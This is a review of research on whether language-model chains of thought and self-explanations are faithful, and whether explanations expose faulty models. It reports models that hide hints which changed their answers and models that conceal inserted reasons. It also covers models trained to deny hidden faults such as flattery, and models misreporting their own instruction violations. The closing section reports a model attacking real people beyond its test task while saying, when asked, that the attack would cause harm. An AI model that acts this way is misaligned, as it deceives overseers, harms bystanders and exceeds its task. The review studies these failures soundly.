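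When the model explains its answer, it processes the earlier conversation again, along with some of the internal states it computed the first time. The explanation might therefore draw on the information that shaped the answer. It might also draw on what people usually say about such cases, since the training text contains many explanations of diagnoses by doctors.

A language model writes its chain of thought before its answer and uses that text as input when computing the answer. The chain of thought can therefore affect the answer, unlike an explanation written afterwards. This makes it a better candidate for a faithful explanation, but it may omit factors that influenced the answer, and the answer may not depend on it.

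Either kind of text can contain both observations ("If he were twenty years younger, I would have said no") and justifications ("Chest pain of this sort is typical of heart disease").

### Hints that change the answer

Researchers seldom know what determined a model's answer, so they often add a factor themselves and check whether the model mentions it. Turpin and colleagues introduced this approach in 2023 by adding biasing features to prompts, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert, or worked examples in which the position of the right answer followed a pattern. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that these features systematically shifted the models' answers, but the chains of thought never mentioned them.

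In 2025, researchers at Anthropic applied the idea to reasoning models, which developers train to write long chains of thought. They gave each model multiple-choice questions with and without a hint pointing to one option. When the hint changed the model's answer to that option, they checked whether the chain of thought mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's did so 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's 39% of the time. Chains of thought that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it. When further training led models to exploit hints more often, the models mentioned doing so in fewer than 2% of cases.

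Young repeated the test on twelve reasoning models with published parameters. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint and then with each of six hints, for a total of 41,832 runs. The hints always pointed to a wrong answer. They worked in 10,276 cases, and Young used two methods to judge whether the chain of thought acknowledged them. In one, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint. The other searched for telltale phrases and sent only the unclear cases to a panel of three language models. One hint merely reordered the options, so it left no phrase to search for. The results for the other five were:

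| Hint | Acknowledged, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, according to phrase search and panel |
|---|---|---|
| The model chose this option in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this option is right | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Data attached to the question lists this option as the answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automated grader expects this option | 77.7% | 80.6% |
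| Someone obtained this answer through unauthorised access | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The phrase search and the judge differ most when the hint is a professor's opinion. A chain of thought can mention the opinion and then present the answer as the result of independent work. The phrase search counts this as an acknowledgement, but a judge who asks whether the reasoning depended on the hint may not. The judge's standard is closer to faithfulness, because a reader needs to learn that the professor's opinion changed the answer, not just that the prompt mentioned it.

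The rates for individual models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% with Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge, and had no clear relation to model size. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, almost twice its score in the Anthropic test. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgement. A single percentage is therefore a poor guide to how faithful a model is, because it depends on the hint and the judge.

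A rough keyword count found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the final answers, which are all that most users read. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. A company that hides the chain of thought from its customers may therefore hide the only mention of what decided the answer.

### Reasons inserted into the chain of thought

A chain of thought might mention a factor that had no effect on the answer. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether the text matters by editing it. They asked three models for lists, such as the five greatest scientists of the twentieth century. That list almost always included Einstein, so they inserted a sentence into the chain of thought, written as though it were the model's own, which said to leave him out. One version gave an extreme reason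 (he is human, and "I" hate humans), and another gave a plausible one (pseudoscientific groups have misused his name). If the model left Einstein out, they asked it why. They did this for fifty lists, each with its own expected item.

| Model | Lists that still had the item (extreme / plausible reason) | Replies that gave the inserted reason (extreme / plausible) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 26% / 44% | 5% / 35% |
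| Qwen3-235B | 8% / 7% | 18% / 71% |
| Qwen3-8B | 8% / 14% | 1% / 14% |

Without the inserted text, over 99% of the lists contained the item, so the chain of thought affected the answer. The self-explanations mostly gave other reasons, such as aiming for a diversity of fields. Hao and colleagues describe this as systematic concealment. They also found that the smallest model's internal activity during these replies correlated with a pattern associated with sycophancy, at up to 0.56.

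Each insertion combined an instruction to leave out the item with a reason for doing so, and the instruction alone might have been enough to make the model omit it. The experiment therefore shows more about the inserted text as a whole than about the reasons in it. A reply that cited only the instruction would not have counted as disclosure. But a reply about diversity of fields mentions neither the instruction nor the reason, so it is unfaithful either way. The experiment also shows that a chain of thought and a later self-explanation can disagree about the same answer.

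Chains of thought that models write themselves may matter less to their answers. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) tested whether sixteen models' answers depended on individual steps. In general-purpose models, under 18% of steps were necessary. For OpenAI's o4-mini, a reasoning model, the figure was 74–88% on five tasks but only 24% on a set of medical questions. A step can contribute without being necessary, since the model may use the other steps to make up for its loss. Even so, the low figures make it risky to treat a chain of thought as a record of how the model reached its answer.

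### Predicting the model's other answers

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, object that planted hints will stop being informative as models learn to ignore them. (In Young's study they were still effective, and changed the answer in 20–45% of hinted runs, depending on the model.) They propose that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict how the model will answer related questions. Their test has four steps:

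1. A model answers a question, such as whether a certain patient has heart disease, and explains its answer.
2. The researchers pick a similar question. For most topics this is another real record from the same dataset that differs in one or two features, such as the patient's age.
3. A second language model, the predictor, guesses what the first will answer to the similar question. It guesses once from the original question and answer alone, and once with the explanation as well.
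4. The first model answers the similar question, which shows whether each guess was right.

If *A*₀ is the predictor's accuracy without explanations and *A*₁ its accuracy with them, the normalized simulatability gain (NSG) is

NSG = (*A*₁ − *A*₀) / (1 − *A*₀)

Suppose explanations raise a predictor's accuracy from 80% to 86%. Its error rate falls from 20% to 14%, so the NSG, the share of errors removed, is 0.06 / 0.20 = 30%. If accuracy had started at 50%, the same six-point gain would give an NSG of only 0.06 / 0.50 = 12%. An NSG of 100% means perfect prediction, and a negative NSG means that the explanations made the predictions worse.

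Mayne and colleagues tested eighteen models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families on 7,000 pairs of questions. The questions covered heart disease, diabetes, breast cancer, income, employees leaving their jobs, bank marketing and moral dilemmas. The researchers averaged the results over five predictor models so that the outcome would not depend on the quirks of any one predictor.

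The explanations improved predictions for every model. The NSG ranged from 11.0% for the tiny Qwen 3 0.6B to 36.5% for Gemma 3 4B, also a small model. For GPT-5.2, predictors' accuracy rose from 72.5% to 82.1%, an NSG of 34.7%. Larger Qwen models gave more useful explanations, but the commercial models showed no such trend. For the Qwen models, the short explanations also helped more than the chains of thought, perhaps because the chains of thought were over five times as long and a predictor had to find the relevant part.

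The results varied more by topic. The average NSG was 42.8% for diabetes but only 6.0% for moral dilemmas. On the dilemmas, Gemma 3 12B had an NSG of −30.4%, which means that predictions of its behaviour were less accurate with its explanations than without them.

Some errors are unavoidable because models can give different answers to the same question. Mayne and colleagues estimated that a predictor that always knew the model's most likely answer would reach an NSG of 77.8% for Qwen 3 32B and 91.0% for Gemma 3 27B. The actual NSG was about 35% for both, so randomness accounts for less than half of the shortfall from 100%.

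### Explanations from other models

Any sensible explanation might help the predictor, regardless of which model wrote it. Mayne and colleagues tested this by replacing each self-explanation with one from another family's model that had given the same answer. They used the three best models from each family.

| Family | NSG with the model's own explanations | NSG with other models' explanations |
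|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

In one example, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would leave her job. GPT-5.2's explanation emphasised her short time at the company, while Claude's cited her low salary, junior position, age and education. The similar question described an employee who had more education and had been there longer. All five predictors guessed GPT-5.2's answer to this question correctly when given its own explanation, and incorrectly when given Claude's.

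Mayne and colleagues conclude that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves, which gives their explanations a consistent but small advantage. Other models' explanations provided between 88% and 95% of the gain, so most of it doesn't require access to the model that gave the answer. The rest doesn't prove that a model introspects. If training has made GPT-5.2 attach unusual weight to job tenure, this could shape both its predictions about employees and its explanations, even if the explanations don't draw on the predictions.

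Explanations may also have helped by making the predictors less inclined to expect a change in the answer. Without explanations, the predictors often expected a change when there was none. Qwen3-32B made this mistake in 38.8% of the cases where the answer stayed the same, and in 20.4% with explanations. Even wrong reasons, if stated firmly, could have this effect by suggesting that the model being explained would stick to its answer. Stronger predictors made the mistake less often and gained less from explanations, about 5 percentage points compared with 11 or 12 for the weaker ones.

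### Misleading explanations

Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if all five predictors guess wrong after reading it. The rate ranged from 5.8% of cases for Gemini 3 Flash to 15.1% for Qwen 3 0.6B. Some of these may be questions that the predictors would have got wrong anyway, so the explanations may not have caused all of the errors.

In one clear example, a driverless car would kill four men if it went straight on and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight on, explaining that since the numbers were equal it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, so that going straight on would kill the women, GPT-5.2 chose to swerve, which would again kill the men. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved in much the same way.

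Some moral philosophers would accept the principle as a justification for the first choice. But following it would mean going straight on in both versions, so it cannot have determined both choices. Each model answered each version only once, so chance could have played a part. Running both versions many times would show whether it did.

Mayne and colleagues looked for the features that are hardest to explain by comparing how often explanations were highly misleading when a feature changed and when it did not. In the income questions, highly misleading explanations were about 1.4 or 1.6 times as likely when education changed (the paper gives both figures), and about 1.3 times as likely when occupation changed. In the breast cancer questions, they were 1.83 times as likely when the change was in whether the patient had had radiation therapy. Tumour severity affected the answers most, but changing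 it made no difference to how misleading the explanations were.

Changes in race, sex and age also made little difference in the income questions. Mayne and colleagues infer that the models mostly had trouble describing how they used relevant features, and were not hiding social bias. The comparison supports this only on average. Explanations failed no more often when race changed than when it did not, but particular decisions could still reflect bias that the models did not state.

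### People as predictors

Most self-explanations are meant for people, who may use them differently. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) asked 28 participants to predict how GPT-4 would answer yes-or-no questions. The participants first saw a question, GPT-4's answer and a follow-up question. They guessed GPT-4's answer to the follow-up, then saw its explanation and guessed again.

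Participants' accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, which is about fifteen more correct guesses in 700 and could easily be chance. Their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. Seeing the question a second time may have caused some of the rise in confidence, but the explanations probably made people much more confident without making them much more accurate.

Language models in the same role appeared to gain far more than people did, about 30 percentage points for a weaker model and 15 for a stronger one. These gains are not quite comparable with people's, because the models could decline to guess, and explanations may have raised their scores partly by making them decline less often. On the questions that people also answered, the models' guesses matched the participants' only about 60% of the time. An NSG measured with language models is therefore weak evidence of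 how much an explanation would help a patient or a loan applicant.

The participants also wrote down their reasoning. Explanations helped when they included a criterion that applied to the follow-up question. One participant read that American school lunch programmes serve eligible students, and worked out from this how GPT-4 would answer when asked whether all students were guaranteed lunch. Explanations did not help when the follow-up changed a condition that the explanation had not covered. Sometimes an explanation turned a right guess into a wrong one. One participant read a comparison between mail carriers and workers in more dangerous jobs, and inferred too much about how GPT-4 would answer a question about police officers.

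### Why useful explanations can be unfaithful

An explanation can improve predictions while naming the wrong cause. Suppose that a bank's model refuses everyone from one postcode area and lends to everyone else. It refuses an applicant from that area and explains that her debt is high. The bank has 100 similar applications on file, none of them from someone with high debt who lives elsewhere:

| Difference from her application | Number | Model's decision | Prediction based on the explanation |
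|---|---|---|---|
| Low debt and another postcode area | 60 | Lends | Lends |
| Low debt only | 20 | Refuses | Lends |
| Job history only | 20 | Refuses | Refuses |

If an observer believes the explanation, she correctly predicts the model's decisions on 80 of the 100 applications. If she would have predicted 60 correctly without it, the NSG is (0.80 − 0.60) / (1 − 0.60) = 50%, higher than any model's overall score in the study by Mayne and colleagues. But the model ignores debt. The explanation helps her predict the decisions because debt and postcode usually change together, just as a surrogate can reproduce a model's decisions by using a correlated input.

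A paired test that changed only the applicant's debt would expose the error. Mayne and colleagues avoid relying on such tests alone because changing one feature at a time can miss the effects of combinations and produce records that make no sense. They instead use similar cases from real data, which preserve the correlations between features. Their method is therefore good at measuring how well an explanation predicts decisions about the people a model is likely to assess, but weaker at identifying which of two correlated features the model used.

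Predictors can also succeed without using the explanation. Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024), in *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, point out that it is hard to stop people from relying on their knowledge of the world instead. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, found the same problem with language models that had to predict the outputs of text classifiers. They chose texts so that the classifier misclassified half of them. A predictor that always gave the correct label would score 50%, but predictors that saw only a description of the task and the names of the categories scored over 70% on several datasets, which means they matched at least two fifths of the classifier's errors. Adding explanations changed their predictions only slightly.

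Poché and colleagues then replaced the category names with labels such as "Class 1", so that predictors would have to learn from the explanations. The best-scoring explanation just revealed the name behind each label. *Logical Satisfiability of Counterfactuals for Faithful Explanations in NLI* (2022) describes a similar objection to earlier tests, that a predictor's success is no evidence about the quality of an explanation that gives away the answer. Mayne and colleagues partly account for what predictors can get right without explanations by subtracting that accuracy. They also test predictors on a different question from the one explained, so restating the answer is not enough.

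A faithful explanation can also fail to improve predictions. If the observer already expected the model to rely on age, learning that it did won't improve their predictions, and the NSG is zero.

Parcalabescu and Frank (2023) object more generally, in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, that tests of this kind show only whether a model's outputs are consistent with one another, not whether an explanation represents the model's true reasoning process. This objection matters less for a black-box explanation, which only has to give the factors that determined the output. The difficulty in testing such an explanation is choosing comparisons that separate the effect of the stated factor from the effects of other possible factors. Hong and Roth do not claim that their own results show a model's true reasoning, and they note that explanations may improve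 prediction while being persuasive rather than faithful.

### Asking for a change that would reverse the answer

A model's explanation is easier to check if it takes the form of a counterfactual. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) had ten Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models classify texts, for example as positive or negative film reviews. Each model then edited the text as little as possible to reverse its own verdict, and classified the edited version. The explanation passed if the verdict changed.

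The share of edits that passed rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size, and larger models' edits also fell more often on words that human annotators had marked as important. Asking the model first to identify the reasons for its verdict made its explanations more plausible but less faithful, because the edits became smaller and closer to the human annotations but reversed the verdict less often.

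A successful edit shows that a certain change would reverse the model's verdict, but not that the model can identify what drove the original one. A model that can recognise positive reviews can replace "dreadful" with "delightful", and almost any competent classifier would then reverse its verdict. Larger models may therefore have become better at the task without becoming better at describing themselves. It would help to know whether another model's edits would have worked as well.

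### Explanations of unexpected behaviour

Most of the questions in these studies have obvious candidate explanations, such as a patient's symptoms or the adjectives in a review. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) looked instead for behaviour that needed explaining. An AI agent read models' responses to real users' prompts, picked out unexpected ones and ran five to fifteen experiments on each, editing the prompt and counting how often the behaviour recurred.

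In one case, a user asked Gemma 3 27B to explain code containing a random-number function whose two inputs were named "max" and "min". The function multiplied a random number by the first input and added the second, so the inputs 10 and 2 gave numbers from 2 to 11. Gemma misstated the range in 26 of 30 responses. Renaming the inputs "a" and "b" reduced this to 1 of 30. The original names had misled the model, even though it traced each step of the arithmetic correctly.

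Chains of thought could miss causes of this sort. Qwen3-8B had to choose two television shows from a list of fourteen and write a story about them. It always chose *Phineas and Ferb*, which was first on the list, and its chain of thought said that the show had been a big hit. When the agent moved the show to the end of the list, the model chose it in only 4 of 30 responses. The show's popularity was a reasonable ground for choosing it, but its position on the list had more effect on the choice.

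Karvonen and colleagues then asked two Qwen models to explain such behaviour, and gave the explanations to five predictors that already had the transcript. The explanations did not help any of them predict which edits would change the behaviour. Mayne and colleagues had reported positive results, and Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the kind of task may explain the difference, which seems plausible. Giving the usual reasons for an answer will often be right for an ordinary diagnosis, but it will fail on cases that researchers selected because their causes were surprising. Users also need explanations most in those cases.

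A model's account of its reasons also depends on how the question is worded. In another test, users gave their own opinion before asking a model whether the author of a Reddit post had behaved badly. This opinion had changed the model's verdict in half of 300 cases. When asked why it gave its verdict, Qwen3-8B cited the user's opinion about 1% of the time, whether or not the opinion had changed the verdict. When asked whether the verdict would have been different without the opinion, it said yes every time. Qwen3.5-397B, a much larger model, said no every time. None of these answers helped identify which verdicts the opinion had changed.

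Training helped with the yes-or-no question. After learning from tens of thousands of experiments on its own behaviour, Qwen3-8B said yes in 82% of the cases where the opinion had mattered and 9% of the cases where it had not, although its training had included no tests of this type. The results were worse when Karvonen and colleagues trained models to write full explanations. These explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because their confident, specific claims were often false.

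The researchers also tested whether a model can predict its own behaviour better than another model can. They trained Qwen3-8B and a Llama model of similar size on the same experiments on Qwen, then compared how well each predicted Qwen's behaviour. Neither had an advantage, and the result was the same with experiments on Llama. Earlier research had found that the same two models were better at predicting themselves in a narrower test with planted hints, so the question remains open. Any such advantage is too small or fragile for a user to rely on.

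Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that anyone who can run a model can experiment on it instead of relying on its explanation. Self-explanations would be most valuable where no clean experiment is possible, such as in finding out whether a model behaved well only because it had recognised a test, but in those cases there is also no independent way to check them.

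## Can such explanations reveal that a model is malfunctioning?

An explanation can expose a fault in a model if the reason it gives is plainly bad, or if it conflicts with what the model does on related inputs. A good reason is weaker evidence that the model is sound, because explanations of faulty models often give good reasons too.

Developers need help finding faults because the usual measure of a model's quality, its accuracy on examples held back from training, can miss them. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, give the example of a model for diagnosing knee arthritis from X-rays that has learned to rely on a hospital's tag in the image. Such a cue is called spurious because it correlates with the right answer in the data but has nothing to do with the disease. *Reproducibility study on how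 to find Spurious Correlations* (2026) points out that held-back examples often contain the same spurious cues as the training data, so the model scores well on them but does worse elsewhere.

### Bad reasons and conflicting behaviour

A bad reason in an explanation is easy to use as evidence of a malfunction, because recognising it takes knowledge of the subject, not of the model. Ribeiro and colleagues mention a medical dataset in which the patient's ID number predicted the diagnosis. Few people would notice this by reading the records, but any doctor who saw "patient ID" in an explanation would know something had gone wrong. The fault might be in the explanation, though, if the model never used the number. A paired test that changes only the ID would show whether it did.

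An explanation that conflicts with the model's behaviour can reveal a fault even when the stated reason is a good one. For example, a bank's letter might attribute a refusal to the applicant's debts although the model would have refused her without any. GPT-5.2's principle about driverless cars failed in the same way. Mayne and colleagues class that case as a "spurious attribution", in which the explanation credits a factor that had no influence, and distinguish it from a "critical omission", which leaves out a factor that did. Spurious attributions are easier to catch because the explanation names the factor to vary. To catch an omission, such as the applicant's postcode, a tester has to think of the missing factor herself.

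A conflict doesn't show that the output was wrong. The bank may have had good reasons to refuse the applicant, and the letter may be the only thing that needs correcting.

### How much a good reason is worth

Suppose that 10% of models are faulty, and that a bad reason turns up in the explanations of 60% of faulty models and 5% of sound ones. Out of 1,000 models, we would expect:

| | Bad reason | Good reasons only | Total |
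|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Sound | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| Total | 105 | 895 | 1,000 |

Of the 105 models with a bad reason, 60 are faulty, so a bad reason raises the chance of a fault from 10% to 57%. Of the 895 models with only good reasons, 40 are faulty, so having only good reasons lowers the chance to about 4.5%. That reduction is useful, but a hospital that bought one of these 895 models would still have about a one in 22 chance of getting a faulty one.

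Good reasons are weak evidence in this example because 40% of the faulty models go undetected. They would be stronger evidence if bad reasons turned up for 95 of the 100 faulty models, since only 5 of the 860 models with good reasons, or 0.6%, would then be faulty. A faulty model can go undetected because nobody examined an input that triggers the fault, because the explanation omitted the real factor, or because the reader did not recognise a bad reason.

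More faulty models will go undetected if someone tunes the explanations to please their readers. Suppose that only 10 of the 100 faulty models now show a bad reason, while sound models show one as often as before. The chance of a fault after a good reason is then 90 in 945, or about 9.5%, barely below the 10% chance without any explanation. After a bad reason, it is only 10 in 55, or 18%. Tuning might also make bad reasons rarer among sound models. If they became rarer in the same proportion, a bad reason would still mean a 57% chance of a fault, but fewer than 2% of models would show one.

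*One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) argues that training finds the easiest route to a reward, so training a language model's chain of thought may make it sound more careful without making the model's computation any more visible, even if nobody intends this.

### Wolves, huskies and snow

The best-known demonstration that explanations can expose a fault comes from the 2016 paper that introduced LIME. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using 20 photographs in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 more photographs, it predicted "wolf" if there was snow or a light background at the bottom and "husky" otherwise, whatever the animal looked like.

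Twenty-seven graduate students who had taken at least one course in machine learning then saw ten of the classifier's answers. Eight were right. In the other two, the classifier mistook a husky on snow for a wolf and a wolf without snow for a husky. The students said whether they trusted the classifier to work in the real world and how they thought it told the animals apart. They answered the same questions again after seeing LIME's explanations, which highlighted the parts of each photograph that had most influenced the classifier's answer.

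| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or the background as a possible factor | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The change is large, but no control group looked at the photographs twice without explanations, and some students might have noticed the snow on a second look. The experiment also didn't include a good classifier, so we can't use it to estimate how often the explanations would have made people distrust one. And the fault was fairly easy to find, since 12 students suspected it without the explanations.

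A companion experiment did include a better model. It used the newsgroup classifier that relied on words such as "Posting", and a second version trained after the researchers had removed many such words from the data:

| Classifier | Accuracy on held-back posts | Accuracy on websites about the same subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.0% | 57.3% |
| Cleaned | 88.6% | 69.0% |

Anyone choosing by the first column would pick the worse classifier. Ribeiro and colleagues recruited people online who knew something about religion but were not experts in machine learning, and showed them explanations from both classifiers side by side. The participants were good at identifying which classifier would work better on the websites. However, they had an advantage over most users, who see one model at a time and have no better one to compare it with.

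### Cues that nobody suspects

Adebayo and colleagues asked whether explanations help someone who does not already suspect that a model relies on a particular cue. They planted one of three cues in the training images for a given category: a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background. To confirm that a model had learned the cue, they added it to images that the model had put in other categories. They counted the model as faulty if over 85% of these images moved to the cue's category, and as sound if under 10% did so for every cue and category. In effect, they judged the explanations against the results of these tests, which compared the model's output on each image with and without the cue.

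They then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, how likely they would be to recommend a classifier of dog breeds for use. The scale ran from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Some participants received a warning about possible spurious cues and others did not. The median answers were:

| Explanation shown | Faulty model, no warning | Faulty model, warning | Sound model, no warning | Sound model, warning |
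|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Map of influential pixels | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Influence of named concepts | 3 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Without a warning, no group clearly rejected the faulty model. Explanations lowered the median from 4 to 3, so they raised some doubt, but the training images raised the same doubt about the sound model. With a warning, only the people who saw named concepts rejected the faulty model. That method works only if someone has thought of the right concept to test.

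Measurements made without human judges help to explain this. The pixel maps highlighted a visible tag when an image contained one, but they were poor at revealing the blurred background, even when the researchers knew to look for it. They also tended to highlight the tag for sound models that ignored it, so a user who trusted the maps would have rejected some good models. The students in the wolf experiment had an easier task because several of the photographs contained a conspicuous cue and the model made two revealing mistakes.

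Adebayo and colleagues studied only image models and did not test LIME. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argued, more hopefully, that some explanations may be effective at detecting unknown cues, and proposed a way to compare methods on that task.

More recent work on sound recordings partly supports both views. *Benchmarking Time-localized Explanations for Audio Classification Models* (2025) describes a model trained to recognise emotions from speech recordings to which researchers had added coughs as a cue. The explanations marked the coughs as important, with an average AUC of 0.92. (AUC measures how well a score separates two groups, here the coughs and the rest of the recording. Random scores would get 0.5 and perfect ones 1.) The paper concludes that this would expose the problem even to someone who did not know about it. But explanations of a model trained on the clean recordings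 also gave the cough some weight, probably because that model had heard few coughs and they disturbed its scores a little. A listener who found a highlighted cough would therefore need to know how much weight indicates a malfunction.

*Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers* (Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes, 2026) proposes looking at many explanations together to find unsuspected cues. The system cuts out the stretches of sound that best explain a classifier's decisions, has AI models describe each stretch in words, and has a language model list the concepts that recur. It found, for instance, a classifier that relied on laughter to detect applause. One explanation that highlights laughter may mean little, but laughter that keeps recurring in explanations of "applause" is hard to miss, even if nobody thought to look for it. A person still has to judge whether relying on it is a fault.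 Laughter and applause often occur together, so the shortcut might work well enough for comedy recordings and fail at a concert.

### Turning a suspicion into a test

In text, researchers increasingly treat an explanation as a source of suspicions and let the model's behaviour decide. *UNMASK* (2026) starts from a candidate cue in a text classifier. Suppose that a classifier of film reviews seems to treat a certain director's name as a sign of praise. *UNMASK* looks at texts where the cue and the right label disagree, in this case negative reviews that mention the director. If the classifier calls 60 of 200 such reviews positive, but only 20 of 200 negative reviews that don't mention him, the rates are 30% and 10%, and 20% overall. The test statistic is

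*z* = (0.30 − 0.10) / √(0.20 × 0.80 × (1/200 + 1/200)) = 5

A value above about 1.6 would already be unusual if the name made no difference, so the name may still be affecting the classifier. This is not yet proved, because negative reviews of a famous director may be milder than other negative reviews, and the classifier may be responding to the milder tone. *UNMASK* therefore generates counterfactual texts for the cues that pass this test.

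*Explanation-Guided Metamorphic Testing of Specialized Language Models* (2026) uses feature attributions to choose which parts of a text to alter. Metamorphic testing changes an input in a way that should have a known effect on the output, often none, and counts any other result as a failure. The failures included recurring patterns, such as models relying too much on names and topic keywords.

In this arrangement, a misleading attribution does little harm because it wastes a test but can't by itself lead us to judge a sound model faulty. That matters because, as *Short-circuiting Shortcuts* (2025) notes, different attribution methods often give different explanations of the same text. A good attribution saves a lot of work, since a long text has too many possible changes to test them all.

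Researchers can measure how often attributions identify the words a model relies on by planting a word in the training data, confirming that the model relies on it, and checking whether the attribution ranks it near the top. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* recommends this over comparing attributions with the words human annotators consider important, which tests only whether an attribution is plausible. It adds that tests with experts doing their real work are still rare. *Short-circuiting Shortcuts* argues that planted words tend to be extreme cases, so a method that finds them may still miss subtler cues.

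### Spotting a single wrong answer

Users often care only whether one particular output is wrong. The evidence on whether explanations help them tell is mostly discouraging. *Are model explanations useful in practice?* (Chen and Talwalkar, 2023) reports a study with analysts who check online purchases for fraud. The analysts saw a model's fraud score, either alone or with an explanation from LIME, SHAP or a similar method, and none of the explanations improved their decisions. This is a stronger test than most because it used real transactions, known outcomes and professional analysts.

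Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, ran an experiment with 308 people who used a language model to answer factual questions. Explanations made people rely more on the model's answers, whether right or wrong, but people relied less on wrong answers when the explanations contained inconsistencies. Readers can notice that an explanation contradicts itself without running the model again, but a wrong explanation that is coherent lacks this warning sign and makes the wrong answer more convincing.

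### Models that report their own faults

Users can also ask a language model directly whether it has done something wrong. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a version of GPT-5 Thinking trained to write a separate report after each answer, listing the instructions it should have followed and stating whether it followed them. Training rewarded the report only for honesty, and admitting a fault never reduced the reward for the answer. In one example, the model had to write a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. It labelled its sentences "(12)" and "(18)" although some had the wrong length, then admitted this in its report.

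Across tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke its instructions without admitting it in 4.4% of cases on average. This appears to be a share of all cases, not just those with violations. The model would then have failed to admit about 9% of its violations if it broke its instructions half the time, or 44% if it did so a tenth of the time. OpenAI found that most of these failures came from confusion, such as not realising that an answer contained a mistake, and a report of this kind can't expose a fault that the model doesn't detect.

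In a related post, OpenAI argues that verifying an honest admission is easier than solving the original task. A model that cheated on a programming test can show how it cheated. In the LessWrong forum discussion *being honest in confessions is the path of least resistance*, a critic replies that this doesn't help when the model reports that all is well, because checking that report is as hard as checking the original answer. Both points seem right, since an admission shows the checker where to look and a clean report doesn't.

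In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 language models to have hidden faults, such as flattering users or inventing citations. Many of the models readily admitted their faults when asked, so the researchers trained them further not to. Admissions fell sharply, but the faulty behaviour remained. This resembles the case of explanations tuned to please, and a denial from one of these models would be very weak evidence that it had no fault.

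An AI agent then had ten guesses to identify each fault. It succeeded in 35.5% of attempts using ordinary conversation and 58.0% using the best tool, which ran a wide variety of inputs through the model and collected the outputs. A version of the tool that left the agent to write its own inputs did no better than conversation, so the variety of inputs probably explains the improvement. However, the gain was small for models that had learned their faults from examples of the behaviour.

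Admissions can also be false alarms. *Did you lie?* (2026) asked three models about four faults that nobody had trained them to have. Llama 3.3 70B admitted to them on 17.5–20% of the relevant questions, and two Qwen models on 0–2.5%. If the earlier calculation assumed that bad reasons turned up for 20% of sound models, instead of 5%, a bad reason would raise the chance of a fault to only 25%. If it assumed 2.5%, the chance would rise to 73%. The same admission can therefore be much stronger evidence of a fault from one model than from another. Some of Llama's admissions may have been true, since one of the faults was inventing citations, which language models sometimes do without special training.

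### Saying that an act is harmful and doing it anyway

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found a conflict between models' answers and their actions. In July 2026, during one of its cybersecurity tests, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted. In October the Institute published *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), which replayed the situation in simulation. The researchers either let a model continue its task or stopped to ask it about the people concerned.

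The researchers also added up to sixteen pieces of evidence that these people were real and not part of the exercise. With about four pieces, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the task. But when left to carry on, it attacked in every replay, even with all sixteen. The comparison covered seven models from Anthropic and OpenAI, and six of them often attacked in circumstances where they said an attack would harm real people. The result depends somewhat on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the person was real, just three models showed a clear conflict between their answers and their actions.

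An auditor who had only asked Mythos 5 for its opinion would have heard a correct judgement and might have concluded that the model was safe. The researchers found the fault because they could compare that judgement with what the model did.

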